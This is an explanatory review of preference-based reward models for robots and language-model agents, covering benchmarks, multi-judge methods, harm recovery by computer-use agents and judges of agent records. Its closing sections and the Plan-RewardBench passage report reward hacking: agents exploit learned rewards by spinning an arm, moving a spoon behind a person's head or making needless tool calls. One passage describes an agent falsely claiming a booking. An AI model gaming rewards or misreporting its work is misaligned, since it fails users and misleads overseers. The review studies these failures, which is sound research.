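In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert doubts that either reading captures what people want. Reinforcement learning was developed for problems with a clear goal, where the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. People's preferences change, even while they are labelling, and depend on how the options appear on screen. Lambert gives the example of choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which has no right answer, unlike the question of who is president.

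A text reply can be judged as a whole, whereas a clip of behaviour is a sample of something that will continue. A preference for a clip therefore usually includes a guess about what comes next. This is a better reason to distinguish the two settings than whether a task has a right answer. Tasks with a right answer do differ from tasks without one, but behaviour includes both kinds, such as pressing a button and doing a graceful backflip.

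Even that is true only when people judge the reply as a piece of writing. Ouyang and colleagues originally asked their contractors whether each reply was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

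## Preferences and general reward models for robots

InstructGPT's reward model could score a reply to almost any prompt, but most robot reward models in the experiments so far covered a single task. Someone who had taught a robot to open a window would have to start again to teach it to open a drawer. A general robotic reward model takes a video and a written instruction, such as "put the glass on the tray", and scores how well the robot carries it out. The Playhouse reward model did this within one simulated house. Newer ones are meant to work for any robot, room or task.

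### Four questions behind one score

In their November 2026 survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues sorted 114 methods by the question each is used to answer. Suppose a robot has to move six glasses to a tray. It has moved three when it knocks one of them onto the floor and breaks it.

| Question | Typical output | After the glass breaks |
|---|---|---|
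| Is it done? | Success or failure | No |
| How far along is it? | A share of the task | Two of six glasses, down from three |
| Which is better? | A choice between two attempts | An attempt with three glasses still on the tray |
| What can still be achieved? | Time left or expected return | At most five glasses, and fewer if the robot is clumsy |

A fifth group of methods combines several of these outputs.

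Different measures of how well a robot is doing can change in different directions after the same action. If the robot puts a glass down to get a better grip, a model that measures resemblance to the finished scene may lower its score, while a model that learned progress from the timing of demonstrations may raise its score, whether or not the new grip helps. The expected return may hardly change, because it depends on how well the robot's policy usually recovers.

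### RL-VLM-F: a vision-language model compares two pictures

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, replaced the human judge in PEBBLE with a vision-language model. A person writes one sentence describing the goal, and the program does the rest:

1. The agent practises, and the program stores camera images of what happens.
2. The program picks two images at random and asks the vision-language model to describe how well each one achieves the goal.
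3. It feeds this description back and asks for a label, which can be "first", "second" or "no clear difference".
4. It discards the pairs with no clear difference and fits a reward model to the rest. Training then continues as in PEBBLE.

Each "clip" is a single image, so the Bradley–Terry formula compares two rewards instead of two sums.

The researchers tested this on seven simulated tasks. On all but cloth folding, the agent did at least as well as one trained by a simulated judge. On the task of sweeping a cube into a hole, the vision-language model's answers worked better than the simulated judge's. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the written reward includes a bonus for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

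Asking the vision-language model for comparisons also worked better than asking it for a score between 0 and 1. In the drawer task, it gave most images a score of 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 throughout. But *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a method designed around ratings makes better use of a vision-language model's feedback than comparisons do. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) keeps the comparisons but trains the policy on them directly.

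Single frames worked badly for Christiano and colleagues, whose robots had to run and hop, but they work here because a still image shows whether a drawer is open or a rope is straight. The method learns a preference about outcomes but almost nothing about how the robot achieves them, since a still image doesn't show whether the robot slid the drawer open or yanked it. In three of the tasks, the researchers even made the robot invisible so that the vision-language model would focus on the object.

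### Robometer: progress, success and preference together

RL-VLM-F still trains a new reward model for every task. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains one model for many tasks, using over a million recordings of people and of 21 types of robot. It adds three outputs to a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. The first estimates progress at each frame, from 0 to 1, and the second estimates whether the robot has finished. The third compares two videos and predicts which one carries out the instruction better.

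For an expert demonstration, the progress labels come from the clock. The target for frame t out of T is t/T, so the second of eight frames has a target of 0.25. This doesn't work for a failed attempt, which may get halfway and then go wrong. A comparison avoids the problem, because it needs only a judgement of which attempt is better. The program creates the comparisons itself, without asking anyone:

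- **Different quality.** An expert's success beats a failed attempt at the same task, and a more complete attempt beats a less complete one.
- **Different tasks.** Given the instruction for one of two videos, that video beats the other.
- **Rewinding.** A video played forwards beats a version in which part of it runs backwards.

The total loss is the sum of a loss for each output. For the comparisons, the network takes both videos as input and produces a single number, which replaces the difference between the two partial returns in the Bradley–Terry loss. The robot trains on the predicted progress, so the comparisons affect the reward indirectly, by adjusting the network that also predicts progress.

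The comparisons still helped a lot. The researchers checked how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new settings, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. A model trained without comparisons reached 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding recordings of failures raised it to 0.64. If there were no ties, these figures would correspond to ordering about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly.

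Robometer's scores also worked as a reward for a real robot arm. Within 45 minutes of practice, the arm's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85%. With an earlier model, RoboReward, it reached 55%. RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, but the difference is large.

Nobody expressed a taste or a priority in any of these comparisons. "Preferred" just means closer to completing the instruction.

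### RRM-Bench-1K: does the score follow the task or the clock?

A common test of reward models for robots is whether their scores rise steadily during a video of a successful attempt. The survey by Liang and colleagues shows that doing well on this test proves little, because a program that reported only the elapsed time, without using the video, got a perfect 1.00, ahead of all the real evaluators.

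Their own benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. The robots ran learned policies, so the failures arose naturally. Annotators marked when each condition of a task started and stopped being true. Four sets of contrasting videos separate success from things that usually accompany it.

| Contrast | Example | What a good evaluator would do |
|---|---|---|
| Action and effect | The robot makes wiping movements, but the stain remains | Score a wipe that works higher |
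| Right and wrong constraint | The robot places an object neatly in the wrong container | Score the correct placement higher |
| Lasting and lost success | The robot shelves some books, then knocks the shelf over | Withdraw the credit |
| Clear and blocked view | The camera can't see the result | Report that it can't judge |

The researchers tested 27 evaluators, including Robometer and general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol. The best were good at ranking whole attempts. For three of them, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one in at least three-quarters of the tasks. A random choice would be right less than half the time. The tenth of attempts that Robometer ranked highest contained about twice the usual share of complete successes.

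Judging an attempt as it unfolded was much harder. The researchers checked whether the score moved in the same direction as the task when the task's state changed. Robometer detected 26% of the setbacks, and only 18% of the setbacks it reported were real. GPT-6.1 Sol detected 36% when it compared two moments at a time, and about a third of its reports were correct. When it was given the whole sequence, 74% of its reports were correct, but it detected only 24% of the setbacks. About nine in ten changes were improvements, so a program that always answered "improving" beat half of the specialised single-camera evaluators on a measure that gives improvements and setbacks equal weight.

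General-purpose models detected drops far more often than placements in the wrong spot, because a wrong placement looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction. The survey plots scores from nine evaluators. When the robot knocked over the bookshelf, five of them lowered their scores, and two ended with higher scores than before. None of the 27 evaluators could report that the camera had missed the deciding moment.

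Training labels based on time probably contribute to this. Rewound videos only partly help, because real setbacks, such as a glass falling, happen in forward time. For now, general reward models are better suited to picking good recordings for a robot to imitate than to rewarding each step it takes. Robometer's results on the real arm show that step-by-step rewards can work when the policy is already fairly competent and the task is short.

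People also object to behaviour that a completion score may miss. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found that three leading reward models gave too much reward to unsafe interactions, poor execution and shortcuts that only looked like doing the task, all of which human evaluators would have penalised. They blame a shortage of recorded bad behaviour, which is costly to collect and which researchers often filter out or withhold. Even a modest amount of such data brought the models' scores closer to human preferences.

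### Doing the task the way someone wants

Two people may want a robot to do the same task, such as clearing a table, in different ways. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 312 simulated tasks that measures task success separately from preference satisfaction. It covers 37 preferences, all stated in words. A program gives each attempt a satisfaction grade of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and a failed task counts as 0.

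The table shows results for π0.5, a robot policy that follows written instructions, before and after it learned from demonstrations of the preferences. All figures are percentages.

| Preference | Success before | Satisfaction before | Success after | Satisfaction after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Motion, such as avoiding part of the table | 97.5 | 24.4 | 90.0 | 85.4 |
| Skill, such as turning a mug's handle outwards | 100.0 | 25.0 | 78.9 | 76.7 |
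| Profile, such as wanting to protect the table, so the mug goes on a coaster | 19.1 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 85.2 |

Before this training, the robot nearly always completed the motion and skill tasks but mostly ignored the preferences. Its satisfaction scores exactly match those it would get if every successful attempt earned the lowest grade above zero. Profiles also lowered success because they change which object or place the robot should choose.

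The robot's learned behaviour was tied to the scenes it had practised in. When the furniture and objects were rearranged, average satisfaction fell from 82% to 28%. In tests where a preference conflicted with the task, the robot followed the task 33% of the time, the preference 29%, and neither 38%. It had learned "handle outwards" more as a way of doing particular tasks than as a general rule.

LIBERO-PeRM includes only preferences that someone can put into words and a program can measure. Li and colleagues taught these preferences through demonstrations, so the results provide little evidence of how well a robot could learn them from comparisons.

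### LEMUR: two judges with opposite wishes

When people disagree, a reward model trained on their pooled answers can fail to capture what any of them wants. Suppose one judge always prefers the faster of two clips and another always prefers the slower. For every pair, half the answers favour each clip. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when both clips have the same score, so the learned reward gives the agent no incentive to speed up or slow down.

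In LEMUR, Adikari and colleagues keep a separate reward model for each judge and train six policies, each with its own balance between them. With two judges, a policy's reward is

w r₁ + (1 − w) r₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the two learned rewards and w is the first judge's weight. Suppose a fast stride earns 2 from the first judge and −1 from the second, while a calm one earns −1 and 1. At w = 0.5, the fast stride wins by 0.5 to 0. At w = 0.2, the calm one wins by 0.6 to −0.4. The policies share their recorded experience, so each can learn from what the others have tried.

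Two of the researchers tested this on a simulated runner. One judged clips by speed and the other by calm, low-effort movement. Each made 200 comparisons in under half an hour. An agent trained only on the first judge's answers took long, bounding strides, and one trained only on the second's kept low and covered less ground. LEMUR produced a policy that partly suited both judges. This shows that LEMUR can work with human answers, though both judges knew how the method worked and had been assigned their preferences.

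The larger tests used simulated judges. LEMUR came closest to matching agents trained on the judges' true rewards, while agents trained on pooled answers made little progress. The scoring favoured LEMUR over single-policy methods because it counted the best of the six policies for each judge separately. In practice, two people who share a robot can't each use their favourite policy at the same time.

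LEMUR leaves the choice of policy to them. Even w = 0.5 isn't necessarily fair, because the scale of a learned reward doesn't show how much a person cares.

### PREC: grouping people with similar tastes

A few dozen answers per person may be too few to train a separate policy for each customer, and a company with thousands of customers would have to check every policy. In the United States, for example, powered exoskeletons for medical use require software validation and clinical evaluation. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called PREC, which serves everyone with a small number of policies chosen in advance.

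Users label short clips "good" or "bad", and different users may see different clips. PREC then works as follows:

1. A network learns to predict how the robot's situation will change after each action. It uses everyone's clips but none of their labels, so mistakes in the labels can't affect it.
2. The program creates one reward model per group on top of this network. The model's average reward for a clip, R, gives the probability that a member of the group calls it good, 1 / (1 + exp(−R)).
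3. It assigns each user to the group whose model best explains that user's labels.
4. It refits each group's model to its members' labels. Other users' labels also count a little, which keeps a very small group from overfitting.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, then trains one policy for each group.

Suppose a user has labelled three clips. The "steady" group's model gives those labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the "fast" group's model gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.504 and 0.072. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, the user belongs to the steady group with probability 0.504 / 0.576, or about 88%.

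Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated robots with 30 simulated users, each of whom labelled 50 or 100 clips. With three or five groups and error-free labels, PREC did better than both a single shared policy and individual policies, both in average satisfaction and among the least satisfied 30% of users. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

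Individual policies probably did worse because each had few labels to learn from, so PREC's advantage should shrink as people provide more labels. The simulated users differed only in how they weighted three fixed qualities, including energy use and stability. The researchers haven't yet tested PREC with real people, who may care about qualities that no one has listed.

### What a success check leaves out

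A program can check whether a robot reached its destination without hitting anyone. It can't tell from this whether the people it passed felt crowded. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, tried to teach a robot good manners in a crowd without human labels. A program compares two clips using three rules:

1. If only one clip contains a collision, the other gets a label of 0.9.
2. Otherwise, the clip in which the robot gets further towards its goal gets a label of about 0.7.
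3. The program adjusts that 0.7 by at most 0.1, depending on which robot spent more time too close to pedestrians.

These labels train a Preference Transformer, whose rewards then train the robot. The researchers compared this with a reward learned from human labels, using three offline learning algorithms and 500 simulated crossings for each combination. Across the three algorithms, the robot succeeded in 94.6%, 95.4% and 90.6% of crossings with the rules, and in 93.2%, 82.6% and 62.2% with human labels.

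But success meant reaching the goal in time without a collision, which is close to what the first two rules reward. In the comparison with the largest gap, the robot trained on human labels collided slightly less often than the one trained on the rules (7.0% against 7.4%), and failed mostly by running out of time, in 31% of crossings. Real pedestrians might find such a hesitant robot annoying or might prefer it, but the ones in the study were simulated and nobody measured their comfort. A real TurtleBot later passed five people without a collision, but that doesn't show whether they were comfortable.

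The rules also put progress ahead of social distance. When neither clip has a collision, the clip with more progress always gets a label of at least 0.6, however close the robot came to people. A clip in which the robot gains a centimetre by brushing past someone is therefore preferred to one in which it leaves a polite gap. Chen and colleagues chose this priority without input from the people walking past.

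The same applies to how gently a robot handles a glass, how much risk it takes to save time, and whether its movements look calm or abrupt. A company can measure any of these, but someone has to decide how much each one matters. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people compare two complete attempts separately on several qualities, which they can name in their own words. A single reward model takes the name of the quality and the video as input, so the same attempt can score well for speed and badly for gentleness.

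## Language-model agents whose text has effects

A user can ignore a chatbot's suggestion to run a command that deletes a folder, but if the same model controls the user's computer, writing the same command deletes the folder. The text is then an action in the same sense as a robot's motor command, and the model's next input depends on a file system, a website or another person.

This changes what people have to judge. In the single-reply recipe, a labeller could read everything that mattered. An agent's last message might say "I've booked a table for eight" when there is no booking, or when there are two. To check the claim, a judge has to read a long record of commands, clicks and results, and inspect the state the agent left behind. Luck matters again, since a restaurant's website may go down during only one of two runs.

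### Fourteen household tasks for GPT-6 Astra

Text can also steer a robot. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) describe their entry to the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of 100 simulated chores such as cooking a brisket, in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*. They trained a robot policy on human demonstrations, but for 14 tasks they used an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra wrote short programs to view the scene, measure positions and set one goal at a time, such as a new position for the gripper. An ordinary controller turned each goal into movements, and the simulation paused while Astra computed its next step.

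Before the test, Astra tried each task on practice versions of the scene. It could save and restore the scene, see which goal conditions it had met and study human demonstrations. Everything it learned was kept in its conversation and notes, and its network did not change. Every test episode started from a fresh copy of the conversation and notes.

A program scored each episode by the share of goal conditions the robot met. Astra averaged 0.639 on the 14 tasks, against 0.108 for the trained policy. Larchenko and colleagues had chosen tasks where the policy was weak, so the gap would be smaller on a typical chore. Astra was also slow and expensive, taking a median of 38 minutes and costing tens of dollars per episode.

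No person judged any of this, and the goal conditions give no credit for a near miss, such as a camera that is almost attached to its tripod. But when an agent plans in words, people can judge its plans much more easily than they could judge joint angles.

### Which recovery would people want?

Suppose an agent posts a spreadsheet of employees' personal details in a company's public chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. It could quietly delete the message, tell everyone who might have seen it, or review all the company's access settings. Any of these might end in a safe state, and people may disagree about which is best.

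Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, treat such a recovery as a trajectory τ from a harmful state to a safe one. Among policies that reach a safe state, the best one maximises the expected value of R(τ), a reward for how well the agent recovers in people's eyes. They assume that something else has already detected the harm. Having people judge full recordings would have cost too much, so people judged written plans instead:

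1. GPT-4.1 wrote 775 scenarios, each describing the harm and the state of the computer, along with several recovery plans.
2. Twenty people with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained what they liked and disliked. The researchers sorted these explanations into eight qualities.
3. Another 230 people rated both plans in a pair from 1 to 5 on every quality, then answered a final question: "which plan would you want the agent to carry out?"

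This produced 1,130 labelled pairs. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how much an extra point on each quality changed the log-odds that people would choose a plan, with the other ratings held equal.

| Quality | What people rated | Effect of one extra point |
|---|---|---:|
| Speed | How quickly the agent could carry out the plan | +0.26 |
| Focus | How well it keeps to the core problem | +0.25 |
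| Side harms | How well it avoids causing new harm | +0.09 |
| Communication | How well it informs the people affected | +0.09 |
| Autonomy | How far it respects users' choices | +0.05 |
| Likelihood of success | How likely it is to work | −0.02 |
| Long-term resolution | How well it prevents a repeat | −0.08 |
| Comprehensiveness | How much of the harm it addresses | −0.32 |

Only speed, focus and comprehensiveness had a statistically clear effect. If one plan scores a point higher than another for both speed and focus but a point lower for comprehensiveness, these figures predict that people will choose it about 70% of the time.

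A thorough plan will often also score well for preventing a repeat, and regression has trouble dividing the credit between overlapping ratings, so the results don't show that people want a job half done. The overlap may also explain why likelihood of success seems not to matter, although nobody wants a plan that fails.

Li and colleagues grouped the scenarios into ten topics and found that the weight of some qualities varied between them. Respect for users' choices mattered most in scenarios about mental health support, and speed mattered most when the agent was routing city traffic. Communication mattered most in scenarios about who gets access to a computer system, and it mattered less on social media than elsewhere. The influence of comprehensiveness and side harms didn't vary reliably between topics.

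People also disagreed with one another. On the 130 pairs that two people judged, Cohen's kappa was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both plans in a pair are equally popular overall, two people made the same choice about 58% of the time. The OpenAI researchers who compared Reddit summaries had agreed on 73%. Li and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a real difference in values. It was partly a result of their instructions to GPT-4.1, which asked for situations with no single best fix. But tired or careless answers would also produce a low kappa, and having the same people judge some pairs twice would help separate the two explanations.

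### From preferred plans to better recoveries

The researchers then trained a reward model on people's final choices, using a standard comparison loss. They started from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 600 million parameters, and training took at most half an hour on one graphics processor. The model takes the scenario, the state of the computer and a plan as input, and gives the plan a score. It isn't given the eight ratings, so the choices are its only training signal for learning when speed matters more than communication.

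Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten plans for each task, the reward model picked one, and Sonnet carried it out. Sonnet could depart from the plan if something went wrong. No agent was trained on this reward. Choosing among plans can improve an agent's behaviour only if at least one of the ten is good. In a second version, GPT-4.1 picked the plan by comparing every pair of plans against written descriptions of the eight qualities. A third version of the agent had no separate plan.

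The test, BackBench, consists of 50 recovery tasks on a virtual computer, with a limit of 15 or 50 steps. This time people judged behaviour. Thirty of them watched videos of two agents dealing with the same harm and chose the better one, counting only what each agent had completed. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their answers estimates that people preferred the version with the reward model to the one without a plan 67% of the time, and the version with GPT-4.1 as judge 61% of the time.

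Some of that gain may have come just from writing a plan. An agent that followed one of its ten plans at random would have been a useful comparison. There is also little evidence that learning from people's choices worked better than giving GPT-4.1 a list of qualities. People preferred the reward model's version to GPT-4.1's about 56% of the time, which is within the margin of error, and when GPT-4.1 judged summaries of the same recoveries, it preferred the GPT-4.1 version 60% of the time. The human judges also had instructions to break ties by speed, which favours a reward model trained on the choices of people who liked fast plans.

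Training on written plans leaves out what can go wrong when the agent carries them out. "Restore the file from this morning's backup" may look like a quick, focused plan, but it can fail if the backup is corrupt or the agent clicks on the wrong folder. However, written plans let people express more abstract preferences than recordings of clicks would. Someone who prefers "delete the message, then tell the people affected" is choosing a strategy that applies equally well to email, where all the buttons are different.

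### Plan-RewardBench: comparing whole records

A reward model for finished behaviour has to read the record itself. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built Plan-RewardBench to test how well automatic judges do this. It has 1,171 pairs of records, each containing the user's messages, the agent's calls to its tools and everything the tools returned. Both agents in a pair had the same request and the same tools. The pairs test whether a judge can recognise:

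- a proper refusal of a harmful request
- an honest response when none of the tools can help
- a plan that respects all the user's conditions
- a sensible recovery after a tool fails.

About 70% of the records come from ordinary runs by various models. In the rest, a program or a language model introduced a fault, such as a broken budget limit or a claim to have used a nonexistent tool.

Language models supplied the labels. Three of them scored each record from 1 to 5, and a program took the median. A further review dealt with serious disagreements, and the researchers discarded the cases that remained unclear. Another model then compared the two records in each pair directly, and only pairs on which it confirmed the label stayed in the benchmark. Two people also judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement with each other, rather than with the models, had a kappa between 0.71 and 0.86, depending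 on the type of task. They agreed far more than the people who compared recovery plans, probably because they had detailed rules about what counts as a serious fault and because the researchers had already removed the unclear cases.

The table shows how often each type of judge picked the better record. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Type of judge | Average over all tasks | Refusals | Hard plans over several turns |
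|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six reward models that score one record at a time | 53–69% | 49–59% | 49–66% |
| Three reward models that compare two records and explain their choice | 65–66% | 57–62% | 59–62% |
| Twelve general-purpose language models that compare two records | 51–70% | 41–85% | 36–69% |

Models that were good at one kind of judgement were not always good at another. GPT-5 was the best judge of refusals, at 85%, but was right only 46% of the time on hard plans over several turns. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so today's best judges may well do better.

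The mistakes followed patterns. Judges often favoured an agent that made needless tool calls over one that just answered the question. They gave credit for repeating, unchanged, a call that had just failed. If a user changed a request halfway through, weaker judges could prefer the agent that completed the original one. An agent trained on such judgements could get more reward by making tool calls that don't help the user.

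Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs of up to about 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The drop was steepest for language models that read both records together and more gradual for reward models that score one record at a time. The evidence for the longest inputs is probably thin, because the average record in each category has fewer than 7,000 tokens and the longest has under 30,000. Still, the trend is worrying for anyone who wants to judge agents that work for hours.

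### Watching the screen

Different agents record their work in different formats, and a log may be incomplete. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems by using what appears on the screen. A program takes a screenshot after each action and joins the screenshots into a video. A vision-language model with 8 billion parameters takes the user's instruction and the video and predicts whether the agent succeeded. Most of the screen stays the same from one click to the next, so the program drops whatever hasn't changed, along with large plain areas. This leaves room for small details, such as one altered word in a document.

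Like many robot reward models, this one learns to judge whether a task succeeded, not which behaviour people prefer. Its 53,000 training examples include human demonstrations (counted as successes), agent runs that people had evaluated, and about 23,000 runs whose results scripts had checked. The demonstrations contained few failures, so GPT-5.2 created some by writing plausible new instructions that the videos did not fulfil, and the researchers checked these by hand.

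On 789 test videos, the reward model was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 80.3% for Seed-2.0 Pro, the best general-purpose model tested, and 75.0% for GPT-5.2. On the part of the test made up of agents' own attempts, labelled by scripts, it scored 82.5%, the same as GPT-5.2 and slightly below Seed-2.0 Pro's 85.1%. It did best where most of the failures were rewritten instructions like those in its training data. This is good evidence that it can detect correctly done work that doesn't match the request, but weaker evidence that it can detect an agent's own mistakes.

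Song and colleagues tested the model as an evaluator but did not train an agent with it. About 17% of the runs it labelled successful were failures, and an agent trained on its labels would be rewarded for those failures too. Some failures are not visible on the screen, such as a harmful program that keeps running in the background after the agent has closed its window.

### Who judges agents at AI companies?

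Training on tasks with many steps is now common. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey from August 2026, describes research and coding agents trained by reinforcement learning over whole tasks. Rewards in such tasks are rare and hard to verify, which can make training stall or collapse. Automatic checks can also be wrong. A program that checks an answer against an old copy of a website may reward an outdated fact, and one that relies on a faulty log may reward steps the agent never took.

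The companies' documents name several sources of judgement but rarely link them to particular kinds of task. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese language model, describes a general training stage that combines fixed rules, reward models that score outcomes, and language models that write evaluations. People also write example replies to guide style. According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026), OpenAI said Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. In Astra's system card, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI attributes part of the improvement in alignment to "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean grading by people, programs or models.

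Anthropic still uses human choices to improve its models. Its *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that crowd workers contribute through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its description of their work doesn't specify whether they choose between single replies or whole agent runs.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, multi-turn interactions had not yet been "widely integrated into training pipelines" for RLHF. Researchers have tried training on them, however. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses preferences between whole conversations, so that a chatbot can get credit for a question that helps later in the conversation. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, describes a version of direct preference optimisation for agents' multi-turn tasks. *InterMT* (2025) provides human preference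 data on conversations that mix text and images, and calls preference data for multi-turn dialogue underexplored.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) raises the possibility that different people should write the prompts and judge the replies, in case the model learns to flatter whoever is asking. This is difficult in a live conversation, which can't continue until someone has chosen a reply. It is easier with an agent's run, which can finish before anyone judges it, but someone still has to read or watch the whole run.

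The statement by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore looks right about human preferences between whole runs, but would be wrong about multi-turn training in general. The evidence for the first part is mostly a lack of published reports, and a company that paid people to compare agents' runs might not want its competitors to know.

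## When the learned reward is about the wrong thing

The usual check on a reward model is how often it correctly predicts choices it wasn't trained on. A model can pass this check for the wrong reason. If the table-clearing robot happens to hold its arm high in every clip people like, a reward for a high arm predicts their choices as well as a reward for plates put away. The difference shows only when an agent trained on the reward behaves in ways nobody has compared.

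### A new agent on a finished reward

Most experiments test the agent that practised while the reward model was still learning. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested whether the finished reward model could train a new agent. Using a simulated judge, they ran the usual cycle of practice, comparisons and fitting, then froze the reward model. They then trained a new agent from scratch on the frozen reward and scored it by the hidden reward.

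Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose hidden reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. The judge compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips over 50 rounds. The researchers varied how long the agent practised between rounds, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. They repeated each setting ten times and trained five new agents on each finished reward.

More practice made the first agent better but the new agents worse. With 8 million steps, the agent practised for 160,000 steps between rounds, so it soon ran well and most of the clips showed good running. With 1 million steps, it practised for only 20,000 between rounds, and the clips showed everything from poor to good running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that after long practice the reward model fitted good running closely but had learned little about the stages before it. The first agent had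 already passed through those stages, guided by earlier versions of the reward model, but a new agent has to start with them.

A more direct example uses a 20×20 grid, divided into two halves by a wall with a narrow gap. The hidden reward favours staying in the "inside" half. The first agents mostly stayed inside, so the clips showed little of the other half, and the reward model's predictions there were close to arbitrary. It sometimes gave an outside cell a higher reward than any inside cell. Some new agents did much better than the first ones, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

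The effect of longer practice didn't appear in a 10×10 room with a reward in one corner. McKinney and colleagues suggest that an agent in such a small world either finds the best policy in every round or explores too little and fails completely.

Someone who needs one robot for one kitchen can keep the first agent and throw the reward away. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method useful only in this way has learned a policy, not a reward. The distinction matters if the owner later buys a robot with a different arm or wants to use a better training algorithm.

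The study used only simulated judges and simple tasks. But the runner's hidden reward is close to a weighted sum of the network's inputs, so the failures can't be due to the reward being hard to represent.

### Loopholes in games with demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues had already run a smaller version of this test in 2018. Their agents first imitated an expert player, then practised on a reward learned from comparisons. In some runs, the program also added its own comparisons, ranking a clip of the expert above a clip of the agent. Combining imitation with the learned reward beat imitation alone in seven of nine games, and demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare and hard to find by chance.

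Those two games and Hero were the ones where new agents exploited frozen reward models. Timing is part of the explanation. The learned rewards followed the true score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and Ibarz and colleagues point out that an agent can exploit a badly timed reward. Suppose a reward model gives the table-clearing robot a point when the gripper nears the dishwasher instead of when the plate goes in. The total for a normal run is still correct, but a robot that moves its gripper back and forth can collect the point repeatedly.

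Contractors also caused problems when they tried to help. They favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting reward led the agent to repeat the same behaviour without making progress. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down deaths, which the game's score doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. In both cases the reward model had learned the contractors' preferences, but those preferences were a poor guide to the score.

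### High accuracy and a spoon behind the head

These failures are more serious because the accuracy check often doesn't reveal them, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Causal confusion means that a model relies on something that accompanies good behaviour instead of on what makes that behaviour good.

The experiments used three simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. To get recordings of varied quality, a trained expert was made to act at random between 0% and 100% of the time. A simulated judge compared every pair of recordings. The reward model's inputs contained all the information needed to work out the hidden reward.

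| Task | Comparisons | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, hidden reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reaching | 780 | 93.9% | 4% | 83% |
| Reaching | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5% | 83% |
| Reaching | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 6% | 99% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 44% | 99% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0% | 97% |
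| Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0% | 97% |
| Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

More data helped a lot with feeding but hardly at all with the other two tasks. The largest set has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only eight times as many recordings (324 against 40), so it contains much less new behaviour than the number of comparisons suggests. The learned reward caused the failure, not the reinforcement learning algorithm. With the largest set, the learned reward for reaching gave the failing policy a total of 45.0 and a policy trained on the hidden reward only 3.4.

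In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction, not closeness to the mouth. These simplified numbers show why the comparisons didn't reveal the mistake:

| Position of the spoon | Reward for closeness | Reward for direction |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
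| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 15 cm behind | −15 | +15 |

The trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Joint speed was slightly correlated with high rewards in the recordings, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. That weight had little effect on the predicted rewards for the recordings, but the agent could get a much higher predicted reward by spinning far faster than the arm did in any recording.

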